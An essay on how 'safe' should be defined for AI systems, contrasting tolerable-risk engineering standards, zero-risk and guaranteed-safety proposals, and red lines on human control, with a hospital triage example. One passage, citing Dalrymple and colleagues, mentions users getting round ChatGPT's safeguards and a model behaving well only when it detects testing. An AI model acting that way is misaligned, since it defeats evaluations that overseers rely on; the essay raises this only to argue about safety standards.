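# What "safe" should mean for AI systems: absolute safety, tolerable risk and differing values

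## What "safe" means in engineering standards

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Lawmakers, buyers and developers all ask for "safe" AI, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some want a system that never harms anyone. Others accept a risk that has been reduced to a tolerable level, or one no higher than that of the driver or doctor the system replaces. For the worst harms, such as mass deaths, some want a fixed limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding.

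In everyday speech, "safe" means that there is no danger, but engineering safety standards use a weaker definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A product can meet this definition and still kill someone, provided the risk of its doing so is low enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the guide for committees that draft standards for particular products.

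*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/IEC Guide 51 as an established reference for safety standards across fields, and finds similar definitions in other standards. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, refers to "unacceptable" risk where Guide 51 refers to risk that is not tolerable, and the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 refer to "unreasonable" risk. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition of the Guide in July 2025, so its definition is still current. The Guide covers any product, process, service or system, including AI systems, though it is not specifically about them.

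### The vocabulary

The Guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong when they are, and how likely they are to be able to avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

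With a kitchen knife, the blade is the hazard and a cut finger is the harm. A better handle makes a cut less likely, but any blade sharp enough to cut food can also cut a finger, so some residual risk remains, and people tolerate it.

In the Guide, "acceptable risk" is a synonym for "tolerable risk". Braun and colleagues prefer "tolerable" because "acceptable" is easy to confuse with whether the public actually accepts a technology. The public can reject a system that meets every engineering criterion.

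According to Clause 4 of the Guide, the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, although every product carries some risk. ISO/IEC advise drafters to name the objective wherever possible and to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, because readers are likely to take them as a promise of no risk. A safety helmet becomes a protective helmet, and a safe floor covering becomes a slip-resistant one, which is more useful because slip resistance can be measured. The Guide later applies the same preference to performance requirements, advising that a standard for a mobile machine should give the distance in which it must stop from 20 km/h, not merely describe its design. An AI developer who followed this advice would replace the phrase "safe medical chatbot" with a statement of how often the chatbot may fail to send a user with stroke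 symptoms to emergency care.

Clause 4 also contains a looser description of "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. This does not match the formal definition, because it excludes a hazard that will probably never cause harm but would kill thousands if it did, even though the risk might well be intolerable. It also excludes hazards that nobody has recognised yet. The formal definition is better for AI, since rare catastrophes and unforeseen failures are much of what people worry about.

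### Getting a risk down to a tolerable level

The Guide's procedure is iterative. The designer starts by identifying the people who will use the product and the others whom it will affect, including those at greater risk because of age, disability or trouble reading the instructions. The designer then identifies the intended use and any misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO/IEC want the design process to account for such misuse even if suppliers blame customers for it.

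The designer then looks for every hazard at each stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal, and estimates the risk that each hazard poses to each group of people. Next, the designer evaluates each risk by comparing the estimate with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the process, because changing the product to reduce one risk can create another.

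Not all fixes are equally good, and the Guide ranks them:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or lowers the risk by changing the product itself.
2. Guards and protective devices, where design cannot reasonably do enough.
3. Information for users, such as warnings and instructions.

The order comes from experience. Protective design features tend to keep working, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC add that information must not substitute for the other measures. If an AI assistant doesn't need to make payments, withholding that ability is a design measure. A filter that blocks suspicious payments is a guard. Small print telling users to check the assistant's work is information, which developers should rely on least under this ranking.

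The loop stops when the risk is tolerable, so everything hangs on where that level lies. Clause 6.2 lists four grounds on which a committee or manufacturer can set it:

- the current values of society;
- the search for the best balance between the ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable;
- the demands that the product has to meet;
- factors such as suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness.

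None of the four yields a number, and they can conflict. The cheapest adequate design may leave a risk that the public finds outrageous, though another society may accept the same risk. Engineers have more specific rules for striking the balance, such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but Guide 51 does not impose one. The draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, similarly requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

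The tolerable level of risk can also change after it has been set. ISO/IEC call for a review in particular when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement economically feasible. A risk that was tolerable when nobody knew how to avoid it may stop being tolerable once the remedy is cheap. AI moves fast enough that this could happen within the life of a single product.

### How large the risk is, and whether to put up with it

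Applying the definition requires estimating the size of a risk, from test results, accident records and models, and deciding whether that risk is tolerable. The decision is a judgement about what people should have to put up with, and in return for what.

William Lowrance made this separation the centre of *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. Mitcham's encyclopedia entry *Risk and Safety* quotes the book's definition: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial on the book, Davis (1976) concluded that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

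On this view, an engineer who declares a reactor "safe" has estimated its risk and judged that risk acceptable, and only the estimate is engineering. The same applies to an AI company that declares its model safe on the strength of test scores. The scores are evidence about the size of the risk, but someone also decided that a risk of that size was acceptable, and readers of the announcement can't tell who.

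Critics have objected to the definition on several grounds. Mitcham reports that in 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger added the condition that the judgement must rest on adequate knowledge, because accepting a risk without understanding it does not make anything safe. That condition seems right, but it is hard to meet for AI, where the developer typically knows far more than the people who bear the risk.

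The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1986 to treating safety as a question of acceptable risk. Safety campaigns used to have a plain goal, the removal of workplace dangers and health hazards. Once people ask which risks are acceptable, he argued, that goal gives way to "studying, weighing, comparing, and judging" matters on which no simple consensus exists. His objection is persuasive as a warning that an industry can use risk assessment to stall. It is weaker against Guide 51, under which removing the hazard by design still comes first and only the remaining risk is open to negotiation.

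The ordinary meaning of "safe" also differs from acceptability, which takes account of what a person stands to gain. A patient with a fatal cancer may be right to accept a highly toxic experimental drug, yet nobody would call the drug safe. This is a good reason to follow clause 4's advice and report the risk and the benefit separately, so that nobody claims the danger is small because the benefit is large.

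The estimate is also less certain than this division suggests. Mitcham cites work by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette for the claim that risk assessments are usually wrong by factors of 10,000 to 1,000,000, mostly because they predict too few deaths. Those factors concern complex situations with poor data, so they shouldn't be applied to car insurance, for example. But new AI systems are complex, and the data on them are often poor. Estimating their risks therefore also takes a lot of judgement about which failures to model, which data to trust and what to assume about users.

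In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York, applies Lowrance's idea to AI, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The phrase "the use of AI" matters because safety belongs to a whole system in its setting. The same diagnostic model may be low-risk in a clinic where doctors check its output but dangerous in one that bought it to make up for a shortage of doctors.

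Habli distinguishes measuring risk from judging whether it is acceptable, and asks to whom it should be acceptable and given what other considerations. Habli argues that this judgement is a social matter in which the people affected, or their trusted representatives, should take part. Habli also wants every safety claim to come with a degree of confidence, since freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain. One way to set out that confidence and the assumptions behind it is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

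Habli's definition of harm stays close to engineering tradition, putting physical health first, followed by damage to property, psychological health and the environment. Some writers on AI safety extend the term to discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Habli asks developers to consider these too, without insisting on whether they belong under "safety" or "responsible AI".

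The Guide's loop is hard to apply to general-purpose models because its early steps require a list of users and uses, and these models have no single intended use. Habli observes that developers of such models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and that businesses with a purpose in mind lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate the risk.

### Harm to people and risk to an organisation

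Guide 51 is about harm, whoever suffers it. Another family of standards uses "risk" differently. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The guidelines are for organisations. The effect can be good or bad, so a product that might sell better than planned counts as a risk. A third edition is at the committee-draft stage.

Two prominent international standards for AI are written from the organisation's point of view. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, mirrors the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), or ISO/IEC 42001, sets out a management system to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". ISO/IEC 23894 concedes in a note that standards define "risk"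 in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion.

The confusion can hurt people. Suppose a hospital fears that an AI tool will injure patients, and buys insurance against lawsuits. The insurance protects the hospital's budget, which is a legitimate objective, but patients are as likely to be harmed as before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) guards against this confusion in its choice of terms. ISO 31000 uses "risk treatment", which includes passing a risk to someone else or simply accepting it. The paper instead uses "risk mitigation" and restricts it to measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which is what Guide 51 means by "risk reduction". It borrows the overall structure of ISO 31000 for managing the most advanced AI, but gives Guide 51 priority on content because Guide 51 aims to protect life and physical integrity.

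An organisation can make its customers' safety one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 tells organisations to consider the effects of AI on stakeholders and the environment, but the protection then depends on what the organisation chooses to care about. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas standards under the EU's AI Act must address risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A company could therefore follow ISO/IEC 23894 faithfully and still not have done the risk assessment that the Act requires. The Act also goes beyond Guide 51 by including rights, since Guide 51 defines harm only in terms of health, property and the environment.

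### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year. An AI tool reads the nurse's notes and vital signs for each patient and sorts them by urgency. The hazard is a wrong ranking that leaves a gravely ill patient in the slow queue. The harm is death or lasting injury from late treatment.

Suppose 1% of arrivals, or 500 people a year, have a condition that cannot wait. In tests, the tool ranks 4% of such patients too low, which would be 20 a year. Staff notice 70% of these mistakes in time, leaving 6 patients. Half of them suffer serious harm, so the risk is 3 serious harms a year.

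The hospital decides this is too many and follows the Guide's order of preference. The developer first changes the design so the tool can never rank a patient with certain abnormal vital signs low. Next the hospital adds a guard, an alarm that makes a nurse re-examine everyone still in the slow queue after 30 minutes. Finally it trains the nurses to recognise the kinds of patient the tool tends to rank wrongly.

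| After this measure | Patients ranked too low, per year | Mistakes staff catch | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 70% | 3 |
| Design change | 10 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Alarm and re-examination | 10 | 85% | 0.75 |
| Training | 10 | 90% | 0.5 |

The hospital has to repeat the risk assessment, because the design change moves more patients into the urgent queue, so everyone in it waits a little longer. If the delay causes another 0.1 serious harms a year, the residual risk is 0.6 serious harms a year, or 1.2 for every 100,000 arrivals.

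At that level of residual risk, the hospital has about a 55% chance of getting through a given year without a harm if harms occur independently, so a first year without one would prove very little. ISO/IEC similarly note that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. The tests may also have made the tool look better than it is. If it still ranks 3% of the gravely ill too low after the design change, rather than 2%, the residual risk rises to 0.85.

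An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose patients over 75 make up a fifth of arrivals and suffer half of the harm. Their risk is 3 per 100,000 arrivals, four times that of everyone else. Braun and colleagues cite Philip Koopman and William Widen, who warn about this kind of "risk subsidy", in which a good overall balance offsets unacceptable behaviour under particular conditions.

The hospital could reduce the risk further or switch the tool on now. Having a second nurse read every set of notes might halve the figure again, but it would cost several salaries that could have paid for something else. More testing would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise, but it would not settle whether 0.6 is low enough. To decide that, the hospital needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule or number that marks where tolerable risk ends. Braun and colleagues point to a gap between a society's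 values, on which such a criterion should rest, and anything an engineer can apply.

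## The case for an absolute standard of safety

Some people would refuse to look for such a criterion. The hospital expects its AI tool to cause about three deaths or lasting injuries every five years, and these people would say that this alone makes the tool unsafe, whatever threshold the hospital sets.

People who call for an absolute standard of safety may mean any of three things. The standard can be a test that keeps any product that might hurt someone off the market. It can be a long-term goal that a society works towards while tolerating products that fall short. Or it can be a condition that nobody may breach, whatever the benefits. A person can hold one of these views without the others.

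### Why people distrust "acceptable"

The simplest argument for an absolute standard is that it matches what people usually take "safe" to mean. ISO/IEC Guide 51 concedes that the public tends to understand the word as protected from all hazards, and recommends using it less. Defenders of the absolute standard argue instead that a company that uses the word to reassure people should have to deliver what they understand by it. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for children doesn't take this to mean that the developer expects a tolerable number of children to be harmed. If a child is harmed, the parent will feel deceived, whatever definition an engineering standard gives. The public may then lose trust in careful developers as well as careless ones.

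People also worry about who decides that a risk is acceptable. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". But in the hospital example, the patient bears the risk of late treatment. Where no guidelines exist, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. A developer could therefore estimate the risk of its own product, choose a level to call acceptable and announce that the product meets it. Zero risk is an attractive standard because it is the only level that a developer can't adjust after seeing the test results.

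The last reason is that nobody can judge a risk tolerable without some idea of its size, and for AI the estimates are often poor. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, a GPT-4-era essay by a member of a European standards working group, compares language models with car parts. Engineers grade car parts by how severe a failure would be, how likely it is to lead to an accident and how easily the driver could avoid one. The essay argues that nobody can run this analysis on a language model, because nobody fully understands what the model can do or why it fails. It concludes that developers should apply the strictest standards, as laboratories do with a virus whose lethality they don't yet know.

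The complaint is still current. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a good argument for making developers carry the burden of proof, but not for requiring zero risk. As NIST points out, being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that the risk is high, and laboratories with the strictest containment still work on the virus.

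### A test with conditions attached

NIST's definition of "safe", taken from the international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, looks absolute. A safe AI system should not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state in which" people's lives or health, property or the environment are "endangered". Unlike Guide 51, this definition leaves no room for a tolerable level of risk. Read literally, it is stricter than a ban on harm because it also rules out near misses, such as a driverless shuttle stopping a hand's width from a child.

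The words "under defined conditions" make the definition usable. A developer can make a promise about how a shuttle will behave on mapped streets, in dry weather and at speeds below 25 km/h, but nobody could promise that it will never endanger anyone in any circumstances, including an earthquake or an attack by hackers. Engineers qualify almost every claim in this way. For example, they call a crane safe only up to its rated load.

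The qualifier also hides some of the risk. Suppose the shuttle is flawless in dry weather, but unexpected snow falls during one trip in 200. The shuttle still meets the definition, but passengers on that trip have no assurance of safety. Whoever defines the conditions can narrow them until the claim is true. For a general-purpose model, which accepts anything users type, conditions narrow enough to make the claim true would exclude most of its use. "Endangered" is also a matter of degree. If a shuttle passes a metre from a pedestrian, someone has to decide whether the pedestrian was endangered, and that decision depends on what level of risk is tolerable.

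NIST doesn't treat the definition as a demand for zero risk. It warns in the same framework that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt can waste scarce resources. But it advises organisations to halt development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Mitigating AI Risk* repeats the definition for operators of critical infrastructure, then adds that safety involves "reducing" the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones, which is a much weaker requirement than the "not" in the definition.

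### Proof instead of testing

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a pass-or-fail standard under which powerful AI should run only with a mathematical proof that it meets requirements set by humans. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best humans at tasks such as programming and hacking, and they assume that some of it will be hostile or used by hostile people. A low failure rate gives little protection against such an opponent, which will look for the rare failures and exploit them.

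A proof would be more reliable. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't do what is provably impossible, and it can't prove a falsehood. Proofs are also far easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People would therefore have to trust the checker and the hardware rather than the AI that wrote the program and its proof. The hardware would not run any program without a valid proof.

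Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not output the virus without a proof that it was harmless. If the group used other software, the chips would not run that software unless it was certified, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require their own proof. The group would have to defeat all of these checks.

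Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI, and they base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. If there is no proof that it stays safe, they reason, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This reasoning seems right for a closed machine. But harm happens outside the machine, to people and cities, and the theorem applies there only once someone has described them in axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such descriptions as an open problem.

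Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a broader research programme, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the seventeen authors. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense needs three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
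- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. The specification would set a limit on the risk of harmful use, and the verifier would check each sequence against that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't think that testing can replace a guarantee of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports developing better theory, but it doesn't support a standard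 of zero failures.

### What the guarantee depends on

Even a correct proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven to meet its specification for n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million.

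They answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. They also want monitors that watch for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over. This is a fair defence of the method, but its guarantees are still conditional on the assumptions being true.

Writing the specification is at least as hard. It is easy to state formally that nobody may log in to a computer without valid credentials. A formal rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a definition of harm, and whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything in the user's life. A developer could use a measurable stand-in, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system may satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose.

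Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the risk to be zero either. Their specification has to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally chosen by collective deliberation. For example, society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of a given size. The guarantee is that the remaining risk stays below a limit. Despite its name, "guaranteed safe AI" is therefore a very demanding way to show that a risk is tolerable, and someone still has to decide what is tolerable.

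Guaranteed safety by design has gained official support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it, and allows for guarantees that cover only some parts of a system. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed a programme on it with £59 million, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

That programme has since dropped a plan to fund a dedicated team to train specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on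 this less likely. The programme now funds general verification tools and uses in cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. Ammann adds that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk, and wants the people affected to have a say in them.

Other recent work points to the specification as the weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying what AI agents plan and do, found that automatic translations of ordinary-language rules into formal ones usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. A verifier can then prove that an agent satisfies a formal rule that doesn't match the original. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a formally checkable model of their surroundings as they act. This may lead to better world models, but it is still a research agenda.

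*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that verification also has a theoretical limit. No finite verifier can certify every system that complies with a policy, because compliant systems can be arbitrarily complex. A regulator could still enforce an absolute standard by refusing whatever the verifier can't certify, but this would keep some harmless systems off the market.

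### Zero as a goal

The best-known example of zero as a goal is Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in October 1997. Its aim is that road traffic should eventually kill or seriously injure nobody. About 540 people died on Swedish roads in 1997. The government kept the roads open and worked towards an interim target of at most 270 deaths in 2007, which Sweden missed badly, with about 470. Sweden met a later target of at most 220 deaths in 2020, when just over 200 people died, though the pandemic had reduced traffic.

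Vision Zero starts from the premise that people make mistakes. It holds the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for making sure those mistakes don't kill anyone, so speed limits should be based on what a human body can survive. Where cars mix with pedestrians, that means about 30 km/h. On faster roads, a cable barrier down the middle means that a driver who is briefly inattentive damages the car instead of hitting oncoming traffic head-on. The policy accepts crashes in which nobody is killed or seriously injured.

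Under Vision Zero no number of deaths is acceptable, so Sweden's figure of 220 is only an interim target. If Sweden had declared 220 deaths tolerable, it could have stopped there. An AI developer with the same attitude would investigate every serious injury its model causes as a design fault, even in a year when it met its target. Guide 51 calls for a review when an improvement becomes feasible, whereas Vision Zero gives designers a reason to keep looking for improvements.

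This approach works for road safety because deaths come one or a few at a time, and engineers can learn from each. It also suits the misjudgements of a triage tool or a driverless car, but not a disaster that kills millions of people or ends human control over AI, because there may be nobody able to apply the lesson.

### Rights and control as conditions

For harms like these, many people refuse to weigh risks against benefits at all. One argument, based on rights, is that a court may not convict an innocent person to reassure a million others. Their relief doesn't compensate the prisoner, who never agreed to the exchange. Similarly, a stranger's cheaper software doesn't compensate someone whom an AI company exposes to a risk of death.

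The argument about control is, if anything, stronger. People who decide that a risk is tolerable can be wrong, and the procedure in Guide 51 deals with this by having the designer assess and reduce the risk again. That only works while humans can still switch the system off or change it. A society therefore needs control to correct all its other judgements about risk, which makes control more than one benefit to weigh against others.

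Three recent appeals draw on ideas like these, and their wording is more careful than the headlines suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Lifting the prohibition would require "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". The prohibition is therefore absolute only until these two conditions are met, and both concern who must be convinced rather than the level of risk.

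The signatories don't all interpret the statement the same way. Bloomberg called it a ban in the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as quoted by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, goes much further and wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, Bengio's standard rules out even the residual risk that Russell's reading could allow.

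Hardin also reports that in a US poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have inferred this from the 5% who support the present, unregulated development. That overstates the result, because someone can dislike the lack of regulation without objecting to a race.

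The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. It defines these as prohibitions on uses or behaviours that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers, as saying that nations "must at least agree on what AI must never do". The campaign endorses no particular red lines, but its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance.

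A government can fully obey a rule like the one on nuclear weapons because the rule forbids an act that the government controls. It can't guarantee compliance with a rule that AI must never kill anyone, because that rule forbids an outcome that no government fully controls. Other examples fall between these two, such as a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. To apply that ban, someone would have to decide what level of capability is too high. Numerical limits for catastrophic risks are meant to settle that kind of question.

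On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

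The "always" applies to human control. Two of the four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree on are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Both are based on the assumption that things will sometimes go wrong. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. For "always" to mean anything in practice, those standards will have to include a way to tell whether humans still have control.

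## Why an absolute standard gives no guidance for action

A safety standard guides action if someone can use it to decide whether to release a system, which of two designs to buy, or when to stop paying for improvements. The case against the absolute standard is that a demand for zero risk settles none of these. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Every system that does useful work leaves some risk, so a zero-risk test fails all of them unless people quietly reinterpret it.
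2. No amount of testing can show that a risk is zero.
3. A zero-risk test can't rank two imperfect designs or mark the point at which to stop improving them.
4. Refusing an imperfect system leaves in place the risks that people already face.

### Every working system leaves some risk

In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) quote with approval the statement "There is no such thing as zero risk" from a work on safety engineering. Physical parts fail, people make mistakes, and software designers can't foresee every situation. The last problem matters most for AI that works in the open world, where a driverless car may meet a mattress on the motorway or a child dressed as a traffic cone.

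More caution helps only up to a point. A car that brakes for every doubtful shadow makes little progress and risks being hit from behind. The hospital in the earlier example could eliminate its slow queue so that no gravely ill patient was ever put in it, but everyone would then wait in one line, and some patients would die before they were treated.

Designers can sometimes eliminate a particular risk, for example by leaving an AI assistant unable to make payments, but they can't eliminate all risk from a system that people still find useful.

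Engineers can be very strict about AI without requiring zero risk. IEC 61508 sorts the safety functions of electronic systems into four levels by how much they have to reduce risk. Sovrano and Masetti report that, as of 2022, the standard advised against using AI at the upper three levels.

When a law demands zero risk, officials have to interpret it loosely to allow any system into use. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found this difficulty in German law. The review sorted the notions of safety in UN, EU, German and UK rules on automated driving into absolute ones, which assume the complete absence of risk, and relative ones, which include some criterion for how much risk is acceptable. None of the rules defines "safety" or "risk", so the researchers had to infer the meanings from the surrounding text.

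| Rules | Notion of safety | Wording behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that may hand control back to a driver | Relative | No "unreasonable" risk, meaning no more than with a competent and careful human driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for vehicles that need no driver within set limits | Relative | Much the same as the UN text |
| German Road Traffic Act and its implementing regulation | Absolute in some passages, relative in others | No danger to life and limb; elsewhere, no significant danger beyond that of ordinary local traffic |
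| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Relative, and the most consistent | An "acceptably safe standard", at least equal to careful and competent human drivers |

Under the German implementing regulation, the authorities must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Nobody can rule them out for any vehicle, so read literally, the regulation prohibits the vehicles it was written to permit. Another passage requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A developer therefore has to aim for no danger, about as much danger as ordinary traffic, and less danger than ordinary traffic, all at the same time.

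Nolte and colleagues expect an absolute standard to cause legal uncertainty. Developers have to balance safety against mobility, and they can't tell whether the law lets them. They must spend time checking their interpretation with regulators, and a court may still have to settle the matter. At worst, absolute wording could keep the technology off the road.

These predictions are based on the regulation's wording, and the paper gives no example of anyone losing a permit because of it. Officials who issue permits under the regulation presumably rely on the relative passages and overlook the absolute ones. A developer can accept this until the first fatal crash, when a lawyer will quote the absolute passages.

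### What a clean test record can show

A surgeon who accidentally cuts a bile duct in 1% of operations of one kind has a 37% chance of doing 100 of them without cutting one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was a reminder for surgeons who reported complication rates of zero based on such records.

The rule of three gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. Let p be the chance of a harmful event in each trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no event in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

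(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

For the surgeon, the bound is 3/100, or 3%. (The exact figure is 2.95%, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for any n above 30.) More operations would lower the bound, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

The same calculation works for driving, with each mile as a trial. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates in its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) that US traffic crashes killed 16,750 people in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill people at no higher a rate, a developer would need about 294 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.02 per 100 million).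 If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 465 million. The rate of fatal crashes is slightly lower than the rate of deaths because some crashes kill several people, so matching it would take slightly more driving.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

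A driverless fleet can now cover the distance. Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But Waymo accumulated those miles by running a taxi service on public roads. Evidence on this scale comes mostly after release, so nobody could meet a rule that required it beforehand.

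Even 294 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars are probably no deadlier than the average for human drivers. Showing a death rate ten times lower would take ten times the distance, and no distance would be enough to show a rate of zero.

The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that every mile is alike. A software update changes the system being tested, and driving in Phoenix in summer is poor evidence of how a system will perform in snow. Developers can strengthen a short driving record with simulations and engineering analysis, but those methods have errors too.

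### Ranking designs and refusing them

The hospital's improvements to its triage tool cut the estimated number of serious harms from 3 a year to 0.6. Both versions fail a zero-risk test, so a hospital with no other standard has no reason to prefer the better one, even though it would cause an estimated 12 fewer serious harms every five years. The hospital also couldn't use the test to decide when to stop improving the tool, because the tool would still fail however many extra nurses it paid to check the notes.

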